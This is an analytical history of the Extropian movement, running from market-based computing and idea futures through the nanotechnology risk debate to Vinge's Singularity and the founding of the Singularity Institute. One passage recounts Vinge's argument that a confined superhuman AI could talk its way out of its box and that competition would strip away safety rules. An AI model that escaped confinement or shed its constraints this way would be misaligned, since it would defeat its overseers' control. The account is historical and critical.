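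Programs could also pay each other. If the payroll program needs a list sorted, it might offer 2 credits, and a sorting program that uses less processor time could undercut its rivals. The equivalent of private property is a rule that no program may alter another's inner workings. A programmer could then build on other people's programs without fully understanding them, much as a baker buys flour without knowing how to farm.

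Miller and Drexler thought the same method could help neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Training such a network requires working out which units contributed to a success, and a market could reward those units. Max More expected these principles to be very useful in building AI out of many cooperating parts.

The design shows how prices could replace a planner, but not that a society could do without a state. Somebody has to write the auction software, hand out the first credits and stop programs from cheating, and the owner of a computer has complete power to do all this. More's definition allows someone to create the conditions for a spontaneous order, but the anarchists among the Extropians needed to explain who would create and protect those conditions when nobody was in charge.

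### Betting on disputed claims

Robin Hanson wanted to use a market to settle disagreements about facts. He presented the idea in 1990, and *Extropy* published his article on "idea futures" in its eighth issue. *The Observer* later called him the movement's chief thinker.

People would bet on a disputed scientific or technical claim, and everyone else could read the odds as the current consensus. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if somebody builds a molecular assembler, a machine that puts objects together atom by atom, before 2010. If the ticket costs 20 cents, the price implies a chance of about 20 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent expects to gain 30 cents per ticket, so she buys, and the price rises. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent sells. Confident people who know little lose money in this market, but they seldom lose any by writing opinion columns.

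Hanson also expected traders to keep the odds on related claims consistent. A ticket for an assembler before 2005 should never cost more than one for an assembler before 2010, because the second pays out whenever the first does. If the first cost more, a trader could sell it and buy the second for a guaranteed profit.

According to More, the odds would be most useful where public policy and funding depended on forecasts of technology. Hanson's proposal is the easiest of the Extropian designs to combine with an ordinary government, because officials could consult the odds and still make the decision themselves. But someone trustworthy must judge whether the claim came true, and few people will tie up money for decades. Bets on human extinction would work even less well, because no one would survive to collect the winnings.

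### A free community at sea

Bell advocated exit, meaning moving to a new political order instead of reforming the old one. His article "Extropia: A Home for Our Hopes" appeared in the same issue as Hanson's. In an abstract he posted later, Bell described Extropia's main feature as the requirement that everyone who joins explicitly agree to do so. Most citizens of ordinary countries never get that choice, because they are born there. He proposed to start by founding a series of small social organisations, each giving its members more freedom to live as Extropians than the last.

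The community would also need a place. In 1994, *Extropy* published Bell's "The Last Free Place on Earth" next to Bill Eichman's practical article on colonising the ocean. Bell had searched maps for shallow water outside every country's exclusive economic zone, the area where a coastal state controls fishing, mining and construction. He later identified the place in *SOC/LAW*, under his pen name, as the Mascarene plateau in the Indian Ocean (Morrow, 1998). He said in the same message that his longer essay on Extropia was still being edited, so more than six years after the first article, the plan still existed only in writing.

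More suggested that Extropians who expected to live for centuries could spend a few of those centuries designing and building a free society in space.

The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* mentions members who favoured private communities with something much like a government, to which all the "initial entrants" would have agreed. Such explicit consent is an attractive answer to the complaint that nobody signed the social contract, but it doesn't cover children born there. More's later answer was that a community may have strict rules if people are free to leave, but leaving a platform in the Indian Ocean takes money and a country willing to accept them.

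Fiction also helped spread the idea of sea settlements. In October 1996, someone reading *Snow Crash* asked the list whether the Raft, the novel's floating settlement, was practical. More pointed them to the two articles in *Extropy*. *Whole Earth Review* had covered the novel too, so an interest in sea settlements is poor evidence of Extropian influence.

### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were programmers and privacy campaigners who wanted to limit the state's power without leaving its territory. They thought strong cryptography would let people talk and trade beyond the reach of officials. In 1991 More had complained about government surveillance of online bulletin boards and asked for better legal protection for email, but the cypherpunks preferred protection that would work regardless of the law.

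Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, gives the best evidence of the overlap. Hal Finney wrote about electronic cash in issue 10. Issue 15 had two articles on digital money and one by More about Hayek's proposal that private banks should issue competing currencies. Nick Szabo, who contributed four articles in all, wrote about "smart contracts" in issue 16.

A bank that handles ordinary electronic payments can see who pays whom, and a government can order it to hand over the records. The cryptographer David Chaum had devised a mathematical way to hide the payer's identity, which works rather like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer writes a random number on a note and seals it in the envelope. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the note. She removes the note and spends it. When the shop deposits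 the note, the bank recognises its own signature but can't tell whose note it was, because it has never seen the number before.

A smart contract is an agreement written as software that carries out its own terms. A vending machine is a simple version, since it hands over the drink when the buyer pays and neither side needs a court. If enough agreements worked like this, people would depend less on the state to enforce their promises. But it is hard to check with software whether a builder has done a bad job.

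Finney and Szabo found an audience in *Extropy* for work that the cypherpunks cared about. The two groups had a practical reason to cooperate, because Extropians who wanted a market without a state needed money and contracts that didn't depend on one. The index doesn't show how many other members were interested. Cryptography protected only part of what the Extropians wanted. It could hide a payment for an unapproved drug, but someone still had to make the drug and mail it.

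### From Spontaneous Order to Open Society

More revised the principles repeatedly. In 1996 Finney reread his old messages and found that in 1991 they had included "Cooperative Diversity" and not Spontaneous Order. A copy on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation shows that More had made the change by August 1992. By January 1996 there were five principles, which members remembered by the phrase "BEST DO IT SO":

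- Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and a future in space.
- Self-Transformation meant improving one's own mind, body and character.
- Dynamic Optimism meant expecting good things and acting to bring them about.
- Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome natural limits.
- Spontaneous Order meant supporting voluntary and decentralised ways of organising society.

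Under the last heading, More listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as what society was leaving behind. He expected a "polycentric" system to follow, in which many independent agents would share power and the market would coordinate their plans.

That August, members of the list began to attack the concept of spontaneous order. Finney remarked that governments could also count as spontaneous order, since in some sense everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous. Daugherty (1996) went further in *Spontaneous Order*, arguing that a planned society exists only in the minds of people who believe in the state, because people's plans interfere with one another and produce an outcome nobody planned.

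More replied that governments may result from a kind of spontaneous order without being examples of it. Property rights and prices guide a market, and he saw no similar rules in the brutality and false beliefs that had produced powerful governments. In another message, More compared governments to corporations, which arise in a market although people design them. Peter McCluskey was puzzled that More thought chance and false beliefs were inconsistent with spontaneous order.

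The critics were right that if spontaneous order means only order that nobody designed, much of what governments do qualifies, and the concept gives no reason to prefer markets. Max More could exclude governments by requiring respect for property rights, but then his preference for markets would come from his belief in property rights, and Hayek's concept would add little. He accepted that not every spontaneous order is desirable.

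On 19 August More announced that he would replace "Spontaneous Order" with "Self-Ownership". He wrote that most people found the term "Spontaneous Order" hard to understand, and that it might suggest Extropians liked all spontaneous orders. One member lamented that it was his favourite principle. By February 1997 More thought he would probably keep both principles, but in the end he used neither name. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the list to comment on a draft with seven principles and a slightly more sober style.

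| Date | Version | Principle about society |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Early list recalled by Finney | Cooperative Diversity |
| August 1992 | 2.01 | Spontaneous Order |
| January 1996 | 2.6 | Spontaneous Order |
| 1998 | 3.0 | Open Society, with Self-Direction as a separate principle |
| 2003 | 3.11 | Open Society and Self-Direction |

In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) supported the rule of law and wrote that Extropians were not attached to any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends. The Institute's FAQ later called democracy an important way to achieve an open society, a large change from the earlier listing of it next to feudalism. But in version 3.0 More kept, almost word for word, the passage rejecting coercion for a person's own protection. He had become more moderate about systems of government, but his view of agencies like the FDA had not changed.

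*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), a history by a sociologist who wanted a more democratic transhumanism, presents the revision as a response to critics and to a growing number of members who were not libertarians. That may be partly right, since Bostrom, whom More thanked for comments on the new version, was organising the less libertarian World Transhumanist Association at the time. But More's messages from 1996 show that he had considered dropping Spontaneous Order for over a year because people misunderstood it. When a member complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* that More had made the new version dull, he denied that political correctness had influenced the changes.

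Hughes also thinks the reading list for version 3.0 still pointed towards anarcho-capitalism. This is fair for David Friedman's book but not for the works by Hayek and Karl Popper, who both wanted a state. The same list includes Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, which was not on the 1996 list, so the Extropians were reading at least one author from Brand's circle by 1998. Kelly's book can't have been the source of their principles, which were already about ten years old by then.

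### Members who were not libertarians

The best figures on the members' politics come from a poll of the list that Hughes reports, taken in February and March 2002. Of those who replied, 56 percent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Another 15 percent chose other political visions, mostly with a minimal state. The other 29 percent chose something else, so Goertzel's statement that the "vast majority" were radical libertarians looks too strong for 2002.

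It may have been truer earlier, since Hughes says non-libertarian voices became more common in the later 1990s. The poll also missed people who had already left, and Hughes says members drove others away by viciously attacking different opinions.

Even the libertarians disagreed about how much government to keep. According to the FAQ, some members accepted public money for basic science, or regulations they thought an open society needed. Others wanted a state that did little except maintain the legal order of the market, and some hoped to experiment with the anarcho-capitalists' market in law. The Institute said that socialists, fascists and supporters of theocracy could not be Extropians. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) no longer specifies any "particular beliefs, technologies, or policies".

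The Australian novelist Damien Broderick participated in the list for most of its existence but didn't share its usual politics. In *The Spike*, a book about the Singularity, he predicted that automation and nanotechnology would put huge numbers of people out of work, and he wanted everyone to have a guaranteed income. He argued that a company replacing its staff with robots profits from the work of all the generations that made robots possible, so the income would be an inheritance that society owes its members. More's theory of property doesn't obviously allow for such a debt, since the earlier generations had traded their work away.

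FM-2030 is harder to place in a libertarian history of transhumanism. An Iranian-American futurist born F. M. Esfandiary, he taught and wrote about "transhumans" long before More founded the movement. In the 1970s he called his politics "UpWing", meaning neither left nor right. He hoped automation would take people beyond both capitalism and socialism by giving them more leisure. He also wanted to replace elected representatives with direct electronic democracy and nations with a world government, whereas Bell was looking for a place with no government.

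The Extropians admired him anyway. He was a friend of More and Vita-More and joined the Extropy Institute. The magazine published a profile of him, and More put his books on the reading list. Yet Hughes finds that they mostly ignored his political opinions, which took up only a few pages of his work. They adopted his hope of becoming more than human but took their politics from Hayek, Friedman and Ayn Rand. Anders Sandberg wrote in 1994 that the libertarian version of transhumanism was spreading fastest online because its supporters were better organised.

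## Risk before AI: the debate over nanotechnology

Before they argued about AI, people in these circles argued about whether nanotechnology, by which they meant building things atom by atom, could end the world. Eric Drexler, who made the danger famous, had also helped to devise the market-based computing that Max More admired.

Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, expected engineers to build molecular assemblers that could make almost anything cheaply, from rocket engines to devices that repair human cells. An assembler that could also copy itself would be a replicator, and thirty rounds of doubling would turn one replicator into about a billion. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a danger that became known as grey goo. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that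 writers worried about runaway self-copying machines as early as the 1910s, but credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale machines.

### Defences before a ban

Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. Engineers could give each replicator a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Hobbyists could experiment inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, and any attempt to open one would set off a charge that burned the contents.

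He worried more about people who would build or steal replicators on purpose. His plan for dealing with them rests on six claims:

1. Somebody will build assemblers, because each small step towards them brings medical, military or economic benefits.
2. Dangerous replicators will be easier to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.
3. No ban can cover the whole world. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, so negotiators would have no obvious place to draw the line, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every laboratory.
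4. A ban in the democracies alone would hand the lead to a more repressive state, which could use the technology to conquer them.
5. A leader who is comfortably ahead can keep early assemblers locked up and use the time to build "active shields", tiny machines that destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells destroy bacteria.
6. Democracies can handle that much power if their institutions are open and check one another.

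Drexler concluded that the democracies should keep their lead, advance cautiously and build the shields first. He opposed an all-out race because the Soviet Union would learn of a secret project and might attack while it still could. He also wanted activists to press for delays to particular dangerous work.

History offers little evidence on whether a ban would fail. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since, so the race he feared never took place. Even if a worldwide ban is impossible, a ban in the democracies would not necessarily hand the lead to a repressive state. If that state depends on research that the democracies publish, the ban would slow both sides.

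Timing is a bigger problem. If replicators are easier to design than shields, the leader needs enough of a head start to finish the shields before anyone else builds replicators. Drexler proposed getting that lead with AI engineers that could do a million years' work in one year. But a rival with similar machines could catch up just as suddenly, and Drexler wrote that a lag of a single day could be fatal. The leader would also need AI it could trust before it had any shields. Drexler thought AI systems could check one another as the branches of a government do, but he had not developed this analogy into a design.

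He wanted the leader to look as unthreatening as possible, yet expected it to gain an overwhelming military advantage and probably use that advantage to stop opponents from catching up. A rival government that read this passage would have a good reason to attack early. Mark Gubrud raised a related objection in a paper on the conference site of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and his wife, Chris Peterson, had founded to encourage debate about nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another war, and that the world would ultimately need a shared security system.

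Drexler also disliked a permanent ban for a libertarian reason. Enforcing it would require policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he thought was roughly as dangerous as the replicators. But his own plan is awkward for an anarchist, because he expected governments to control the leading project.

He proposed "fact forums" to help them judge what was safe. Opposing experts would cross-examine each other before a technical panel and leave the policy decision to others. In a trial at Berkeley, two scientists who disagreed about health hazards at the Love Canal chemical dump agreed on eleven statements of fact, which the panel also accepted. The result is encouraging, but experts can't take measurements on a machine that hasn't been built, as they can at a chemical dump.

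### Stewart Brand's part

*Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) explained nanotechnology to general readers and had a foreword by Stewart Brand. Brand writes there that he had followed Drexler's ideas since 1975, when Drexler was an MIT undergraduate working on space settlements and Brand was editing the *Whole Earth Catalog* publications. After *Engines of Creation* appeared, Brand wrote to the Foresight Institute for literature and soon joined its board of advisers. He noticed that researchers in several fields were moving towards nanotechnology without knowing of each other, and urged Drexler and Peterson to bring them together. The first Foresight conference on nanotechnology took place at Stanford in 1989.

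Brand admits that his old colleagues were an unlikely audience for nanotechnology. At the Whole Earth publications, "technofix" had been a dirty word, because a clever device for solving one problem might cause worse ones. He later made exceptions for personal computers, which decentralised control of communication, and for satellites, whose pictures of the Earth helped the ecology movement. He hoped nanotechnology would change people's perspective in the same way, and asked how the world could have a "careful carnival".

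Brand's foreword is stronger evidence than the magazines' book notices, because it shows that the Whole Earth network and Drexler were in direct contact and not just reading the same books. Brand is more likely to have contributed a method than to have shaped the argument about risk, which Drexler had published before Brand joined the board.

### Stories or odds

Brand was working part-time for the Global Business Network, a consultancy he had helped found. He writes that futurists all discover they can neither predict the future correctly nor force it in the direction they want. Scenario planners therefore write several very different stories about the future and test strategies in each, looking for a "robust" one that can adapt to whatever happens.

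Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, the thirteenth chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, tells four stories about how nanotechnology might be developed. In the first, everybody rushes to develop it, and a careless military group builds a replicator that eats everything. In the second, the democracies ban the technology, governments and extremists continue developing it in secret, and disaster follows. In the third, Japan, Europe and the United States drift into a secret arms race. The last story ends well because the democracies do their research openly and work together while keeping critical technology from dictators.

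Unlike scenario planning, probability estimates let an official compare how risky two policies are. Suppose she believes that a ban has a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe through secret programmes, and that open development has a 30 percent chance of doing so through an arms race. On these invented figures, she should choose the ban. A scenario planner without figures sees only that each policy fails in one of the scenarios, and looks for a precaution that would help in both. She avoids false precision about a machine that doesn't exist, but she can't tell how much it is worth spending to prevent an unlikely disaster.

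The chapter also falls short of Brand's method because it hardly tests the same strategy in different worlds. The ban comes only after researchers have built primitive assemblers and published their techniques, which is about the worst time for one. The chapter tests cooperation in a world where the democracies already trust each other. A fairer test would have included an early ban and an attempt at cooperation among the rivals of the third story.

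### Bill Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, told the audience at the 1989 conference that scientists couldn't ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, and he stopped worrying about it. In 1999 one of them told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of its safeguards naive.

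In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories, and because their products could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, modelled on the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He wanted inspections and a code of conduct for scientists, though he accepted that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He rejected Drexler's shield because he thought nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

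Joy also quoted two estimates of humanity's chances. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about robots had first alarmed Joy, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy did not say what period either estimate covered, and neither measures how much relinquishment would reduce the risk.

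John Markoff, a journalist who had written about the WELL, covered Joy's essay as news and reported that Joy was breaking with a usually optimistic industry (Markoff, 2000).

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he argued that broad bans would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He expected defensive "blue goo" to exist by the time anyone could make grey goo. At Davos, Joy suggested that ordinary people should at least be able to vote on whether such research continued. A comment signed "CP" in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy at World Economic Forum* answered that people also develop technology in countries without a vote. Drexler had made much the same case in 1986.

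Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, disagreed with the idea that technology follows its own path. Joy had written that humanity had "no brakes", and they thought he had overlooked the ways society slows technology down. As late as 1974, experts had predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators and wary customers had held back genetically modified crops within a few years.

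Their examples count against Kurzweil as well as Joy, since people slowed profitable technologies without a perfect worldwide ban. But slowing a technology is enough only if the world can survive the cases that aren't prevented, and it might not survive even one runaway replicator. They also listed natural-language processing among the inventions that are always said to be imminent, but it has since become widely used.

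### Rules written by technologists

The Foresight Institute had begun drafting rules before Joy's essay appeared. Twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson and Mark Miller, met for a weekend in Monterey, California, in February 1999. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) is the sixth version of the rules. It advises against replicators that can evolve or use living things as raw material. A safer machine would carry no instructions and run only on encrypted ones sent from outside. Professionals, companies and governments score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

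Jacobstein's precedent was the rules that the US National Institutes of Health wrote for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their plans for review. Nanotechnology organisations were harder to persuade, which Jacobstein attributes to the document's open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation.

He argues that even a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. The same argument applies to voluntary rules, which those people would also ignore. Jacobstein largely accepts this. He says a determined adversary could get round most guidelines, and that stopping one may take monitoring and an artificial immune system. He therefore still relies on Drexler's shield as a last defence. He also hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to support enforceable law, but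 wanted the least restrictive law that would keep people safe.

Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. In a footnote to his own essay, however, he cites David Forrest's argument that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. Presumably no insurer could either, which would make the requirement difficult to meet.

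In his preface to *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler had written that such decisions were too important to leave to "a handful of specialized researchers". The Monterey group was itself small, although it later published its drafts for comment.

### Drexler's second thoughts

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines. A factory could instead combine many specialised devices. Jacobstein compares a device removed from such a system to a light bulb pulled from its socket. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) presented the paper as an admission and said that talk of grey goo had long hampered rational debate. By then novelists had taken up the idea. University of Toronto Magazine cites Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny robots infect people.

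The headline overstates the change. In 1986 Drexler already thought that engineers could prevent accidents, and he feared deliberate misuse more. The new paper removed the main reason for building replicators, which made an accident less likely. A hostile group could still build one as a weapon, and the Foresight guidelines still included a warning about that.

### From nanotechnology to AI

Several arguments and practices from this debate reappear in AI safety. Drexler and Joy reasoned about machines that nobody had built, and they thought a single failure could be final, an idea close to Bostrom's later definition of existential risk. Drexler's argument that someone careful should lead development gives people who fear AI a reason to build it. Like the Foresight guidelines, AI companies' voluntary safety policies are rules that developers write for themselves.

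Yudkowsky's proposed treaty combines a worldwide agreement with military force, both of which Drexler expected to fail. Their approaches differ partly because of the hardware involved. Drexler worried that a hacker in a basement might be close to a breakthrough, whereas Yudkowsky's treaty depends on dangerous AI needing data centres large enough to find and bomb.

Drexler applied his argument to both nanotechnology and AI from the start. His 1986 chapter on strategy warns against suppressing "nanotechnology and AI" in the democracies alone. Some Extropians knew this debate, since Mark Miller helped to draft the guidelines and Jacobstein thanks a "Max Moore", almost certainly Max More, for comments on the fifth version.

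The evidence linking the nanotechnology debate to the later movement's funders is weaker. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, reviewed atomically precise manufacturing, its name for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, and was "highly uncertain" how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding it up. In notes of a conversation from Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler describes how simple molecular printers might lead to nanofactories. The funder clearly knew his work, but these documents concern manufacturing and don't show where its views on AI came from.

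Staff at the AI companies could have learned the same habits elsewhere. Joy took his fear of an arms race from the history of the atomic bomb, and Jacobstein took his model of self-regulation from the history of genetic engineering. Both histories are familiar to people who have never heard of the Foresight Institute.

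## The Singularity: from a magazine essay to a research programme

Drexler had expected AI systems that could do engineering to speed up nanotechnology. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the arrival of such machines would matter more than anything they built. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

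### From smarter machines to an "intelligence explosion"

Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Researchers might build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single mind.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

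All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected progress to become much faster once superhuman minds existed. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, but people can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than it does. He thought superhuman minds would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. These minds could also build still more intelligent ones, each in less time than the last.

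The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not addressed the most disturbing consequence, that the machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

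Vinge's argument for ever-faster progress is thin. He writes only that there "seems no reason" why superhuman minds would not create better ones more quickly. But the easy improvements may come first, and progress could then slow down. If each step is twice as hard as the last and each new mind works only one and a half times as fast, every step takes a third longer than the one before.

Vinge considered that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected that if the gap was that large, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate its design. Hardware has kept improving since then.

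### Why Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent it

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen even if every government feared it. He argued that automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding an advance only ensures someone else gets it first. Drexler had argued against a ban on nanotechnology in much the same way. Vinge cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, but for other points, and the argument was familiar from the nuclear arms race, so he may not have taken it from Drexler.

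Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge argued against this by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While the masters think for an hour, the prisoner has more than a century to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. This prisoner is only a faster human, whereas Vinge expected a "strongly superhuman" mind to differ from a person as a person differs from a dog. He doubted that a dog's mind could produce one human insight even in a thousand years of thinking.

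Builders could also give the machine built-in rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous versions without them.

Vinge's case against bans and rules assumes that competition outweighs fear. The later history of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which Brown and Duguid cited against Bill Joy, suggests that it doesn't always. Vinge also thought people could still influence the "initial conditions", as a small push can start an avalanche. But if competition defeats every restriction, it may also defeat attempts to influence those conditions.

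Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", using computers to enhance people, would be a safer path. His suggestions included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and better use of the internet. But in the end he could not call this path safe. He worried that it might create a "sinister elite", and that because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

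Vinge describes an outcome that may be worse than extinction, in which minds equal to human ones survive as components of larger machines. Some of these minds might be so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. In the best outcome, humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. But a mind that lives for thousands of years must grow or start repeating itself, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. Vinge concludes that the new era would be too different to judge as simply good or evil.

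### Brand's invitation and the unpublished issue

In his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (1993), Stewart Brand writes that the idea had "haunted" him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He invited Vinge to contribute to the summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, which Brand was guest-editing. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and he later sent a revised copy, which appeared in the winter issue.

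The introduction is direct evidence that the Whole Earth network spread the idea of the Singularity. It also shows that Brand had found the idea in science fiction, so his circle did not originate it. In his later chapter *The Singularity*, Brand asks what happens "if our technology just keeps accelerating". That is broader than Vinge's question, because Vinge thought fast progress without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of riches.

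On 19 December 2002 the novelist Charlie Stross told the Extropians list that the magazine was planning a whole issue on the Singularity, probably for spring 2003. The invited writers included Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Cory Doctorow and Jaron Lanier. Stross hoped for "a sledgehammer assault on the barricades of ignorance".

The issue never reached the printer. The Infinite Matrix's *Runcible Ansible* (2003) reported that the magazine had no money for it and was asking readers to help with the printing costs. In a note to *The Panopticon Singularity*, his own contribution, Stross explains that Alex Steffen had commissioned it for issue 111, but that the magazine effectively ended with issue 110. Walljasper (2004), in *Whole Earth Review*, dates the closure to late 2003. Some of the articles survived as files online, according to Rukavina, in *What happened to Whole Earth?*

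Stross published his draft himself. He warned of a total surveillance state, and in an extract in Boing Boing's *Panopticon Singularity* (2004) he imagines officials enforcing every forgotten law, including those against jaywalking and chewing gum in public. This danger requires a powerful government but not a superhuman mind, so by 2002 people were already using "Singularity" for quite different fears.

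### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky discovered the idea independently of Brand. In a message that another member of the Extropians list quoted on 1 December 1996, he says he first encountered it in Vinge's postscript to a short story. Two years later he told Hanson that reading Vinge had "transformed my life". Brand and Yudkowsky both drew on Vinge's fiction, so their shared interest is not evidence that one influenced the other.

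On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" (*Sites*, 1996). The page gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996) calculated a date for the Singularity in *Nanotechnology*. Computing power was doubling every eighteen months. He assumed that once computers matched the human brain, they would take over the research and think faster with each doubling. The first doubling after that would take eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. These periods add up to three years, at which point computing power would become infinite. Yudkowsky put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the last three years bring the date to about 2025.

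In the same message he admitted that these arguments were "totally implausible". They assume that research depends only on the speed of thought, but engineers also have to build factories and run experiments. The year 2025 passed without infinite computing power. This counts against the calculation but not against Vinge, whose predicted range extends to 2030.

Yudkowsky also wanted to separate the Singularity from Extropian politics. In a proposal that Hal Finney quoted on 30 November, Yudkowsky suggested writing a pamphlet, because he thought the idea of the Singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture. In the message about Vinge's postscript, he told members not to use the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He still called himself a libertarian in 1999, so this was a decision about publicity, not a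 change of belief. But it made the idea easier to take up for people who had no interest in More's principles.

Several members disliked his enthusiasm. Anders Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship" and saw no more evidence for the Singularity than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996) quoted him with approval in *Singularity-worship* on 2 December and added that the Singularity "really is just science fiction stuff". Forste preferred to work on free software, and thought Unix had succeeded because its designers let it evolve, unlike "constructivist-rationalist" systems such as Windows NT. Hayek had used similar terms to criticise people who try to design a society from scratch.

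Yudkowsky answered the same day that "we should make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else". He considered whether these "Powers" would be ethical a question for after the Singularity, and for the time being his answer was "of course". Later that month he argued that a sufficiently intelligent Power would question its goals and begin to search for the meaning of life, though he admitted he could not rule out that some might lack ethics. Hara Ra, another member, replied on 28 December that substituting "God" for "Powers" turned the discussion into theology. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, has since compared the split over AI to a religious schism.

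Yudkowsky's wish for speed depended on his confidence that intelligence would bring good values, a belief he later gave up. Peter McCluskey had already offered a motive that did not require this belief, writing that the more sudden the transition, the easier it was to imagine one person deciding between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. Sandberg answered on 5 December that this much responsibility would frighten most people, who would probably ask politicians to make sure it never happened.

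The critics also predicted that belief in the Singularity would make people passive. Yudkowsky did not believe this until a professor who was breeding more efficient chickens read his web page and talked of retiring, because he thought everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* on 21 August.

### The Singularity Institute

In 1996 Yudkowsky put human enhancement ahead of AI, because he doubted that an unenhanced person could design something so complex. By 1998 he was writing about a "seed AI", a program written by people that would then improve itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, his attempt to sketch a complete path there, he wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real". *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards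 it.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000 and aimed to build such an AI. According to Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, it was at first essentially the SL4 mailing list, whose small membership consisted of transhumanists, Extropians and a few AI researchers. This overlap in membership is good evidence that the institute descended from the Extropians, although its purpose was much narrower than that of More's movement.

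Maisonneuve also reports that the young Yudkowsky worried that a superintelligence might destroy everything people care about. His messages from 1996 show little of this worry, so the article, written about ten years after the founding, may have attributed his later views to his younger self.

Ray Kurzweil drew curves of accelerating technology and treated the outcome as more or less inevitable, while Yudkowsky thought it depended on how people prepared. When Yudkowsky asked him at public events what anyone could do about it, Kurzweil had no answer. Despite this disagreement, Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and then a board member, which brought it his fame and helped it raise money. More than nine hundred people attended its 2009 conference.

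### One project or a whole economy

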